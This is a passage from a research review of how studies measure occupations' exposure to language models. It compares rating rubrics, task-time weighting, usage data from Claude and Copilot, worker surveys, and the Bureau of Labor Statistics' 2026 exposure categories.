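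In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed falls from 19% to 3% if only what a chatbot could do by itself is counted, and rises to 49% if E2 is counted in full. The shorter version that Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024 shows a similar gap, with 1.8% of jobs having over half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, and just over 46% once likely software is included. Most of the exposure in these studies came from software that people expected to be built.

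Exposure tended to rise with pay and with the preparation a job requires. On the human beta scores, occupations needing little or no preparation averaged 0.06, those needing two to four years averaged 0.47, and those needing more than four years averaged 0.43. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, found that the risk of automation fell mainly on low-paid work. Eloundou and colleagues also list 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any of their measures, including dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes.

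Human raters and GPT-4 disagreed about which occupations were most exposed. Interpreters and translators had the highest alpha, the share of tasks directly exposed (labeled E1), in the human ratings, at 76.5%. Mathematicians had the highest in GPT-4's ratings, at 100%. By the most generous measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations "fully exposed," compared with 15 for the human raters. Full exposure means only that an LLM, alone or with added software, could halve the time needed for every task in the occupation.

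### How much each task should count

The office job above has known time shares. Real occupations do not, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

The simplest weighting counts all tasks equally, which changes the office job's beta from 0.65 to 0.625. If core tasks count double, as in the main scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and translating notices is the only supplemental task, beta drops to 0.57. Neither weighting closely tracks the time spent on each task. The paper mentions that barbers have curiously high exposure when the weights ignore importance, presumably because keeping records then counts about as much as cutting hair.

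Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate time shares from how often people do each task. O*NET surveys workers about whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale. Bouquet and Sheffi convert each answer into a number of occurrences per year: 1 for "yearly or less", then 4, 24, 104, 260 for "daily", 780, and 2,080 for "hourly or more". Workers who never do the task count as 0. The average across workers is the task's expected yearly count *n*, and its share of the job is

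πᵢ = nᵢ ÷ Σⱼ nⱼ

A task's share of all task occurrences equals its share of time only if every occurrence of every task in the job takes equally long. Suppose a bookkeeper prepares a bank deposit every workday, pays suppliers about twice a week, and closes the books four times a year. The yearly counts are 260, 104 and 4, so closing the books makes up about 1% of occurrences. But if a deposit takes 15 minutes, a round of payments half an hour, and closing the books two eight-hour days, the yearly hours are 65, 52 and 64. Closing the books then takes about 35% of the time.

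Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much the problem matters. When they assumed that each non-routine task takes twice as long as a routine one, the original shares accounted for 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed it takes five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. But the test covers only differences between routine and non-routine tasks, and the bookkeeper's three tasks are arguably all routine.

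Bouquet and Sheffi's best-known result is that E2 tasks account for about 52% of the US wage bill but only 42% of employment. The gap arises because E2 tasks are more common in well-paid jobs, not because of better weighting, since both figures use the same time shares. They spread each occupation's pay over its tasks in proportion to the task shares, so the figures can't show whether employers pay more for exposed tasks than for other tasks in the same job. E1 tasks make up about 15% of both totals.

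Routine cognitive tasks make up 67% of the labor in E1, while non-routine cognitive tasks make up 70% of the labor in E2. This fits the idea that tasks with explicit steps were the easiest for a chatbot on its own. But language models assigned both the exposure labels and the routine labels, so the pattern may partly reflect what models associate with the word "routine".

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, tried to estimate the missing durations. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare pairs of tasks from the same occupation and pick the one that takes longer each time someone does it. They turned these comparisons into a ranking, then used a program to search for durations that fit the ranking and, when multiplied by O*NET's frequencies, add up to a seven-hour working day. If several solutions were possible, the program selected one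 with a large gap between the longest and shortest tasks. For 64% of occupations, it found no solution until the researchers dropped part of the ranking.

As a check on the estimated rankings, 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, ranked tasks by length. The estimated rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This is encouraging, but the workers only ranked the tasks and did not record their hours.

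The new weights changed some occupations enormously:

| Occupation | Exposed, by core and supplemental weights | Exposed, by estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A massage therapist has several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans, but spends most of the day giving massages. An actuary has many unexposed tasks, such as testifying before public agencies, but they take little time compared with analyzing statistics and calculating premiums. Accounting for time spent on tasks lowered exposure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs, and analytical occupations such as economists and statisticians replaced them. The list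 uses labels produced with an updated prompt, so it differs slightly from the one newspapers printed in 2023.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains just 1.3% of the variation in their time estimates. Frequency alone did little better. Task rankings by frequency and by estimated time were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative. If their durations are roughly right, frequency is a poor substitute for time. The actuaries' 89% still depends on a model's estimates of which tasks take longer, and actuaries were not among the five occupations they checked. It is safer to conclude that task weights can greatly change an occupation's ranking than to rely on the exact new ranking.

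### The separate scale for full automation

Halving the time a task takes is much easier than doing the task without a person, so for the *Science* version of their study, Eloundou and her co-authors had GPT-4 rate tasks on a separate scale for full automation. GPT-4 put very few tasks in the top band.

The August 2023 working paper has no automation scale and includes only a warning that exposed tasks cannot necessarily be fully automated. Later researchers have mostly used the exposure labels, probably in part because there are no human ratings for checking GPT-4's answers on the automation scale.

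Some studies have built their own measures. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates tasks from 0 to 3 by how much of a task's core employers could move away from human labor in a particular country, given cost and reliability. A task scores 1 if a tool helps with it without materially reducing that labor. The top score, 3, can mean that a task is "mostly automatable", so it does not require end-to-end automation. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings alongside an automation index that combines technical capability with business risk. In that index, a high enough risk rules out automation however capable the technology is.

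### From a chatbot to an agent with a browser

Raters in 2026 still judge whether a system could halve the time a task takes, but the system they imagine has changed. In a new rubric by Mouchel and colleagues, it is an agent, a language model that can plan several steps and carry them out with software tools. It can browse the web, fill in forms, manage e-mail and calendars, and edit files in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace with the worker's permission. It has no custom connection to a company's internal systems.

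| | 2023 rubric | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| System behind E1 | Text chatbot, about 2,000 words of input | Agent with a browser and office software |
| Current facts from the web | Need added software (E2) | Part of the basic system (E1) |
| Typical reason for E2 | Long documents, web search, company files | Internal databases, compliance checks, long-term monitoring |
| Images (E3) | Still images only | Also video |

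Finding this year's tax rules online and summarizing them would have been E2 in 2023 and is E1 under the new wording. Booking a restaurant table has probably moved the same way, since the agent can use the reservation website. Suggesting live replies to a customer service agent is E2 in both rubrics, because the software needs the customer's records at that moment. The rules for E0 are also more precise. Giving a speech is E0, but drafting it may be E1. A task that mixes the two gets the label of the part that takes most of the time.

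Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs with news and research passages as evidence. Six of the seven labeled a larger share of tasks E1 than the 13.5% GPT-4 had labeled in 2023. The share labeled E2 or E3 fell from 41.4% to between 12% and 24%, depending on the model. Some of these tasks became directly exposed, as the new wording would suggest, but others moved to E0, even though the 2026 system can do much more.

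The change in labels does not measure progress in AI, because the raters and their instructions changed along with the rubric. GPT-4's 2023 ratings gave tasks an average beta of 0.348. Under the 2026 rubric, the seven models' average was 0.311, about a tenth lower, when they were given the evidence and its accompanying instructions, and 0.465, about a third higher, when they were not. The seven models are also fairly small and may underestimate the larger systems they were judging, and nobody outside the project has validated their labels.

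Many studies still use the 2023 labels. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* uses the human raters' labels, and *The atomic structure of work* uses GPT-4's. The labels may be the right choice for studying what happened to jobs in the first year after ChatGPT, since they describe roughly the tools workers had then. They describe 2026 poorly, because an ordinary subscription now includes much of the added software that raters in 2023 could only imagine. Mouchel and colleagues argue for treating old scores as specific to their date and repeating the measurements regularly.

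Old labels can also affect data that look independent of them. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the AI company Anthropic uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings to filter its measure of what people use its Claude models for. A task that GPT-4 labeled E0 in 2023 scores zero on that measure, however many people now use Claude for it.

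## Do the indices agree with each other and with actual use?

Exposure indices for language models mostly agree that computer and office work is more exposed than manual work. They disagree about how many workers count as exposed and which occupations are most exposed. They predict actual use only moderately well. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the best of them explained about half of the variation between occupations in the share of workers who use AI, and much less of the variation in use between individual workers.

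Researchers find out what people use AI for at work mainly by sorting chatbot conversations into tasks or by asking workers. Each method misses things that the other picks up.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic in March, examines which of the tasks that a language model could speed up were already being automated at work. Massenkoff and McCrory combined O*NET's tasks, the 2023 exposure ratings, and records of what people used Claude for in August and November 2025. They call the resulting measure observed exposure.

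As Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, the score of task *i* is

rᵢ = [work-related uses ≥ 100] × [2023 rating ≥ 0.5] × αᵢ

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first requires at least 100 observations, to protect privacy and exclude unreliable counts. That minimum is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of around four million observations. The second is a feasibility filter that removes every task with a 2023 label of E0. The last factor, α, is 0.5 if people use Claude only for help with the task, 1 if Claude does the task by itself, and in between for a mixture. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the working time each one takes.

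The hypothetical office job from the discussion of labels had a beta of 0.65. If we also make up usage figures for it, its observed exposure is less than half that.

| Task | Time share | 2023 label | Work-related uses | α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to customers | 0.40 | E1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Find answers in the company's files | 0.30 | E2 | 40 | – | 0 |
| Receive visitors | 0.20 | E0 | 150 | – | 0 |
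| Translate notices | 0.10 | E1 | 300 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Whole job | 1.00 | | | | 0.30 |

Searching the files is below the floor. Receiving visitors is above it, perhaps because people ask Claude to write welcome notes, but the filter still removes that task. Drafting letters counts at half weight, no matter how many letters people write with Claude.

In the best-known result, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covered 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But some of the gap comes from how coverage is calculated. Purely augmentative use counts half, so 33% coverage could mean that the tasks with enough use to count take up anywhere between 33% and 66% of working time. Coverage also excludes work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

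Part of the gap between rated exposure and actual use is probably real. The 2023 ratings label the task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they have never seen Claude do it. They list legal limits, special software and the need for a person to verify the result as possible reasons that use falls short.

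Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero because none of their tasks meets the minimum threshold.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that their formula involves many judgment calls, such as the choice of floor and the weight of one half given to augmentation. They report that the ranking of jobs barely changes under many other choices. This is reassuring about the formula, but all of those alternatives use the same Claude data.

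The underlying data also change. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) counts five public releases of Claude usage data, covering December 2024 to February 2026. The last three releases report consumer conversations separately from enterprise use, in which a company's own software sends requests to Claude.

### Microsoft's Copilot score

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) classified each of 200,000 anonymized conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot open to the public, by user goal and AI action. The user goal is the work activity that the person wants help with, and the AI action is the activity that Copilot performs. If someone asks how to fill in a customs form, the user goal is to prepare a document and the AI action is to give advice.

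The most common user goals were gathering information and writing. The most common AI actions were providing information and assistance, writing, teaching, and advising. The difference between goals and actions matters when interpreting a score. A tax adviser's work could match many AI actions because members of the public ask Copilot about their taxes, even if no tax adviser had ever used it.

Tomlinson and colleagues combined the frequency of each activity, how often Copilot succeeded at it, and how much of it Copilot could handle into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. The highest-scoring groups include computer and mathematical occupations and office and administrative support. The Copilot score isn't filtered by the 2023 exposure ratings, so it is a more independent check on them than Anthropic's measure is.

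According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, most of the AI data in the score date from 2024, and the final version adds a 2025 classification of tasks as physical or not, made with GPT-5. The conversations are therefore older than the Claude data and predate the common use of AI agents.

### What workers say they use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US adults aged 18 to 64 online, with about 5,000 respondents in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Thousands of tasks are too many to ask each person about, so workers first gave their occupation and then saw the ten detailed work activities with the highest O*NET importance ratings for it. They ticked the activities they did (4.7 on average), then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

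In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six exceeded 70%. Adoption was lower for individual tasks. Only 2.8% of tasks had adoption rates above 50% among the people who do them, and the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks at work sites or collect biological specimens from patients.

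They then compared the adoption rates of occupations with six exposure scores.

| Exposure score | Correlation with adoption | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 0.73 | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, zeta | 0.70 | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, beta | 0.63 | 40% |
| Webb | 0.48 | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, alpha | 0.21 | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.08 | under 1% |

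The score that did best dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and is based on a survey about human abilities. It did slightly better than the scores designed for language models. Alpha, which counts only tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up in 2023, did badly. Zeta did much better, probably because it also counts tasks that needed added software, and a lot of that software existed by 2025.

The pattern is similar for tasks. Across O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than its detailed work activities, alpha explained 7% of the variation in adoption, beta 34% and zeta 44%.

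Predicting which workers use AI is much harder. A worker's detailed occupation explains only about 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work, so no index of occupations can explain more than that. Zeta and the 2021 score each explain 8 or 9%. Zeta explains less than 3% of the variation in whether a given worker uses AI for a given task.

Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains 11% of the variation, while the task and worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues think learning is part of the explanation, since someone who has figured out how to use AI for one task can try it on another with little effort. Current users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users.

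Enthusiasts may start earlier and use AI for everything, so Bick and colleagues ran another test. For each of a worker's tasks, they calculated how commonly other people use AI for that worker's remaining tasks. The more common this was, the more likely the worker was to use AI for the original task. This supports the learning explanation, provided that enthusiasts don't choose jobs with tasks that people commonly use AI for.

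### Where exposure and adoption differ

Bick and colleagues use a simple model of the decision. Worker *i* adopts AI for task *t* if the gain is larger than the cost:

gₜ > μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

The gain in productivity is *g*. The barrier μ affects everyone who does the task, for example when the task involves confidential data. The term ξ covers the worker's own skills, experience and willingness, and ε covers whatever makes this task unusually hard or easy for this worker. An exposure score estimates only *g*. Workers can make little use of AI for a task with a high score because the score is wrong, because of rules about the task, or because of who does it.

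AI use falls furthest below predicted levels in clerical jobs. Based on their zeta scores, 54% of receptionists and information clerks were predicted to use AI, but only 8% did. For medical secretaries the figures were 61% and 17%, and for bank tellers 52% and 18%. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardized procedures, compliance rules, restrictions on confidential data and limited technical skills explain the gap, but they don't test these reasons separately.

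Workers in some occupations used AI far more than their exposure scores predicted. Adoption was 80% among chief executives, compared with a predicted 52%, and 71% among special education teachers, compared with 39%. Bick and colleagues note that workers in such jobs tend to have a lot of autonomy. That description fits chief executives better than laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose adoption was 49% compared with a predicted 21%. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that size an adoption rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Because these occupations were singled out for having the largest gaps, a few of the gaps are probably due to chance.

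Survey and chat data differ widely for some jobs. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure on Anthropic's measure, but only 30% of them told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI. Data entry keyers score 67% on Anthropic's measure, and 27% reported using generative AI. Computer programmers score high in both the survey and the chat data.

The likely reason is that a company can use AI for customer service without its employees using it. Massenkoff and McCrory report that requests from companies' software increasingly involve the main tasks of customer service representatives. If a bot answers the easy questions, the representative who handles the rest may truthfully say they don't use AI. The survey also misses AI that people don't notice, such as writing suggestions in an e-mail program, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower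 bound.

### Whose conversations are in the logs?

The most common objection to chat logs is that a platform's users don't represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

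They measure how heavily a platform represents an occupation by dividing its share of conversations by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations ÷ share of employment

For consumer Claude, this is about 9.4 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.08 for food preparation. More conversations from the same platform would not help, because they would come from the same kinds of users.

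Yin and Ogut built exposure scores from the 2023 ratings and each occupation's share of conversations, then divided out ψ. They estimated the link between exposure and employment with and without this correction. The correction shrank the estimate by 93% with Anthropic's data and by 42% with Copilot's, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. Even without the correction, replacing consumer Claude data with enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate.

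The choice of ranking could also affect where retraining money goes. If a hypothetical $10 billion program were allocated using a ranking based on platform use, 39% of the funds would go to occupations that do not count as exposed under a ranking weighted to the workforce.

Observed exposure is partly protected from this problem because the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give counts only whether a task is used, not how much. A programming task with a million conversations gets no more credit than one with 100, so programmers' heavy use can't inflate their score without limit. But the 100-observation minimum works against occupations with few Claude users, since their tasks may never reach it. The correction that Yin and Ogut propose is also incomplete, because it adjusts for which occupations use a platform but not for which of their tasks those users bring to it.

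Yin and Ogut still see value in the logs because no survey has as much detail about what active users do, or could provide it as often. They think platform data are better evidence of AI augmenting a platform's users than of AI replacing workers elsewhere.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

Even with a perfectly representative set of users, the number of conversations about a task would not show how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues break the number down as follows:

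Conversations about a task = how common the task is × adoption rate × conversations per use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of workers write status reports and 10% of those use AI for them, while 5% of workers design websites and 60% of those use AI. If each use takes one conversation, status reports get more conversations (4 for every 3), although their adoption rate is one-sixth as high. If designing a website takes five conversations, website design gets more.

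O*NET also describes many tasks by their purpose, while a conversation often shows only the activity. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analyzing data. In O*NET, this belongs to "Research topics in area of expertise". A program that classifies the conversation without knowing the user's job may assign it to an activity about analyzing data to find trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

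Generic activities therefore collect conversations from all kinds of jobs. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O*NET assigns to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Many people in other occupations also edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of a broader task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. A researcher who then converts activities into occupations will attribute these people's editing to the occupations for which O*NET lists editing as an activity.

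The ten most common activities account for 46% of AI use in Claude data, 53% in ChatGPT data and 61% in Copilot data, compared with 22% in the survey. The correlations across all 332 activities are low:

| Data sources | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
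| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The correlations of shares overstate the disagreement, because a single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each platform. The platforms' rankings of activities are fairly similar to each other and somewhat similar to the survey's. The similarity between platforms is still weak evidence of accuracy, because their methods of sorting conversations may produce the same errors.

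Grouping the activities into 37 broader categories raises the survey's correlation with both ChatGPT and Claude data to 0.54, but its correlation with Copilot data only reaches 0.21. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities such as writing, instead of forcing them into O*NET's tasks. Writing was the most common use of AI in both earlier rounds of their survey and the ChatGPT data.

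### The filter inherited from 2023

Because it sets every E0 task to zero, Anthropic's feasibility filter guarantees some agreement between observed exposure and the 2023 ratings.

The filter discards little usage overall, since Massenkoff and McCrory found that only 3% of Claude usage fell on tasks rated E0. But it could matter more for occupations in which most tasks are E0, where a few discarded conversations may be all the use there is. The filter is also likely to discard more usage as AI systems take on work they could not do in 2023.

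Mouchel and colleagues measured how well the 2023 ratings predict use with and without the effect of the filter. Using 3,391 tasks, 257 of which had positive observed exposure, they calculated how often a randomly chosen task with positive exposure had a higher rating than a randomly chosen task without it. Ties count as half, so chance would give 0.5. The result was 0.766 for all the tasks and 0.543 for the 1,863 tasks they class as feasible, where the filter has no effect.

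That is close to chance. The ratings in this group have only two values (0.5 for E2 and E3, and 1 for E1), so the result implies that the share of tasks labeled E1 was only about nine percentage points higher among tasks with use than among tasks without it. The 2023 labels can largely separate the tasks people use Claude for from those they don't, but mostly through the distinction between E0 and the other labels.

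Massenkoff and McCrory's own figures look more favorable, with 68% of Claude usage falling on E1 tasks. The two findings are compatible because the 68% is a share of usage, while the test counts each task once. A few very popular programming tasks could therefore account for much of the usage but have little effect on the test.

### How many workers count as exposed?

The seven open-weight models that rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs for Mouchel and colleagues did better on the same test. Among the feasible tasks, their combined ratings scored between 0.642 and 0.670, depending on the version. An average of seven ratings can take more values than a single label, which helps break ties, but rounding the averages to the same three values left most of the advantage intact.

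The new index has two main versions. One weights all seven models equally, and the other uses the weights that best match observed exposure on Claude. About 92% of the tasks in that measure have a score of zero, so the fit favors models that give low ratings. Qwen3, the model with the lowest average rating, gets 51% of the weight, and two of the others get none.

Mouchel and colleagues then counted the US workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. They repeated the count for different values of δ, the credit a task gets if it needs added software or image capabilities.

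| δ | 2023 ratings | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the same 2023 labels for the same tasks, the count of highly exposed workers ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% to 57% of the workforce. The cutoff at 0.5 makes the count especially sensitive to δ, the weight given to E2 tasks. An occupation with 20% of its time in E1 tasks and 70% in E2 tasks scores 0.2 + 0.7δ, which is 0.375 at δ = 0.25 and 0.55 at δ = 0.5. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore adds all of that occupation's workers to the count.

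The new index is less sensitive to δ because its models gave fewer tasks an E2 or E3 label. Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do when δ is 0 and far fewer when δ is 1, so whether exposure appears higher or lower than it did in 2023 depends on δ.

The choice of δ is a judgment. Data on use can show which value ranks occupations best, but the evidence conflicts. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the 2023 ratings matched adoption best with δ at 1. The correlation with observed exposure on Claude was highest, at 0.64, with δ at 0.5, and fell to 0.58 with δ at 1. Neither result is enough to determine how many workers to call exposed, because a score can rank occupations well and still be too high or too low for all of them.

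Some individual occupations moved a long way. At the usual δ of 0.5, the version fitted to Claude use changed these scores the most:

| Occupation | 2023 ratings | New index, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The 2026 rubric labels a task by its most time-consuming part, which lowers the scores of jobs that involve being physically present or responding in real time, even if AI could help with the paperwork. Scores can therefore fall even though AI did not get worse at transcribing speech between 2023 and 2026. People also use AI for some tasks with low scores. Of the 1,288 tasks with positive observed exposure, the fitted version rates 304 as E0. Most of these 304 include some drafting or record-keeping, where people can find AI useful without saving half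 of the task's total time.

These large changes are exceptions. Across all 923 occupations, the rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the fitted index is 0.91. It drops to 0.54 if δ is 0, so even the ranking of occupations depends on how much weight added software gets.

Fitting the index to Claude use also changes who would qualify for help. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5% under the fitted index, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version with equal weights for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

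### Disagreement at the top

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven leading exposure measures in 2026. The measures agreed least on the most exposed occupations, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (2026). Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites an earlier Budget Lab comparison, in which many occupations ranked differently on exposure than on use.

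The seven measures would disagree somewhat about the order of the most exposed occupations even if all of them were good. These occupations have similar scores, so small errors can change their order. Measures can easily agree that accountants are more exposed than roofers and still differ on whether accountants are more exposed than paralegals.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think the more basic reason for the disagreement is that a single exposure score mixes three questions: how much reasoning a task needs, whether somebody has to be physically present, and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. Drafting a legal brief takes expert reasoning but no physical work, while sorting recycling by hand is the reverse. Two indices that weight these barriers differently will disagree about a task that is easy for AI in one respect and hard in another.

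Three language models rated every O*NET task on each question separately. By these ratings, tasks that take up 40% of US working time are within AI's reach and face neither physical nor regulatory barriers. Another 20% faces barriers from professional standards, laws or the need for a morally responsible person. Rating the questions separately makes it easier to see why a task gets a low score, but the scores still depend on language models as raters.

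Exposure scores can depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same tasks and the same 2023 rubric to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Two published indices may therefore differ because they used different models, even if they define exposure in the same way.

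The US government has dealt with the disagreement by combining measures. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high groups. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations are in the very high group. They include customer service representatives and web developers, though the Bureau expects employment to fall by 2035 in the first occupation and grow in the second.

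The Bureau built the categories from five outside measures. Three are theoretical: the 2021 index by Felten and colleagues, the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a set of ratings that Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues produced with GPT-3.5. The other two are Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's Copilot score. The Bureau first converted each measure to percentile ranks, so an occupation that scores higher than 80% of the others gets 0.80. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Seventy-five occupations lacked a score on at least one measure, so the Bureau estimated the missing scores from the other measures and the occupation's broad group.

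The five measures are less independent than they look, because three of them depend on the 2023 rubric from Eloundou and colleagues. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same rubric, and Anthropic's measure filters tasks by the resulting ratings. The rubric especially affects the combined theoretical rank. This is the median of three ranks, two of them based on the rubric, so it always falls within the range of those two. If they are 0.70 and 0.75, the combined rank has to be in that range, even if Felten and colleagues rank the occupation at 0.20.

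The Bureau warns that the theoretical measures describe AI as it was in mid-2023 at the latest, and that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters. It also stresses that the categories are relative. If AI improved enough to double every occupation's score on all five measures, each occupation would stay in the same category.

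## Does breaking into steps make a task more exposed?

Breaking a task into steps helps AI mainly because a person or a program can then catch mistakes between steps. There is little evidence that decomposable tasks are more exposed for any other reason, and newer AI systems can often work out the steps themselves. The indices compared above can't settle the question because none of them rates decomposability separately.

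### Decomposable, routine and separable

Decomposability is the degree to which someone can write a task out as explicit steps. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the example of preparing a tax return, which consists of gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission.

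A task that can be broken into steps is decomposable, but it is routine only if rules determine what to do at every step. Some steps may call for judgment: a tax preparer could quickly list the steps in preparing a return and still struggle to decide whether to claim a doubtful deduction.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga sort tasks by what a manual for them could contain, which helps distinguish routine tasks from decomposable ones. For a routine task, someone could write a complete procedure. For a task that needs judgment in context, they could write only guidelines, and for one that needs years of expertise, only advice to consult a specialist. A task is decomposable if its steps can be listed, even if no one could write full instructions for each step. Some routine tasks, such as stamping the date on a letter, have hardly any steps to list.

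Decomposability also differs from how easily a firm can separate a task from the rest of a job. Landing an airliner follows a checklist, but an airline can't hand the landing to someone outside the cockpit. Translating a poem is hard to break into steps, yet a publisher can easily send the poem to a freelancer.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has ten steps, AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. The chance that all ten are right is

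0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now suppose that someone checks each step and has AI retry it once if it is wrong. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a correct result rises to

(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

This calculation assumes that the checks are perfect and that errors are independent, so a failed first attempt doesn't change the chance that the second fails. The table shows what happens when either assumption is false.

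| Arrangement | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| One check at the end, and one retry of the whole task | 84% |
| A check after each step, and one retry of that step | 97.5% |
| The same, but the checks miss a fifth of the errors | 89% |
| The same with perfect checks, but half of the failed steps fail again for the same reason | 78% |
| The same with perfect checks, but every failed step fails again | 60% |

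Recurring errors are a bigger problem here than checks that miss some errors. If AI misreads a tax rule, it may well misread it the same way on the second attempt. The preparer can then use the check to catch the error, but still has to do the step by hand.

Errors can also be correlated across steps. If AI fails mostly on a few difficult clients, its mistakes fall in the same returns, and more of the remaining returns are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the chance of a correct result without any checks is 95%. Assuming that errors are independent therefore exaggerates both the harm from a long series of steps and the benefit of retrying.

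Writing down the steps changes these percentages only if someone uses the steps to check the work. Checking after each step also reduces how much work AI has to redo. It repeats half a step per task on average, compared with four steps when the only check comes at the end, because it then has to repeat the whole task 40% of the time. But someone has to make ten checks instead of one, and the extra work may outweigh the gain.

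### When one check covers several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues study when it pays to skip the checks in between. In their model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, and a worker can complete each step in one of three ways:

- by hand;
- with AI help, by making a request and checking the output, and repeating this until the output is right;
- automatically, with AI passing the output straight to its next step and nobody looking at it.

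An AI chain is an unbroken run of steps done by AI in which a person checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might define a business question without AI, then have AI fetch the data, analyze it and draft a report. The data scientist checks the report and presents it. The fetching and analysis are automated, and no one checks their outputs separately.

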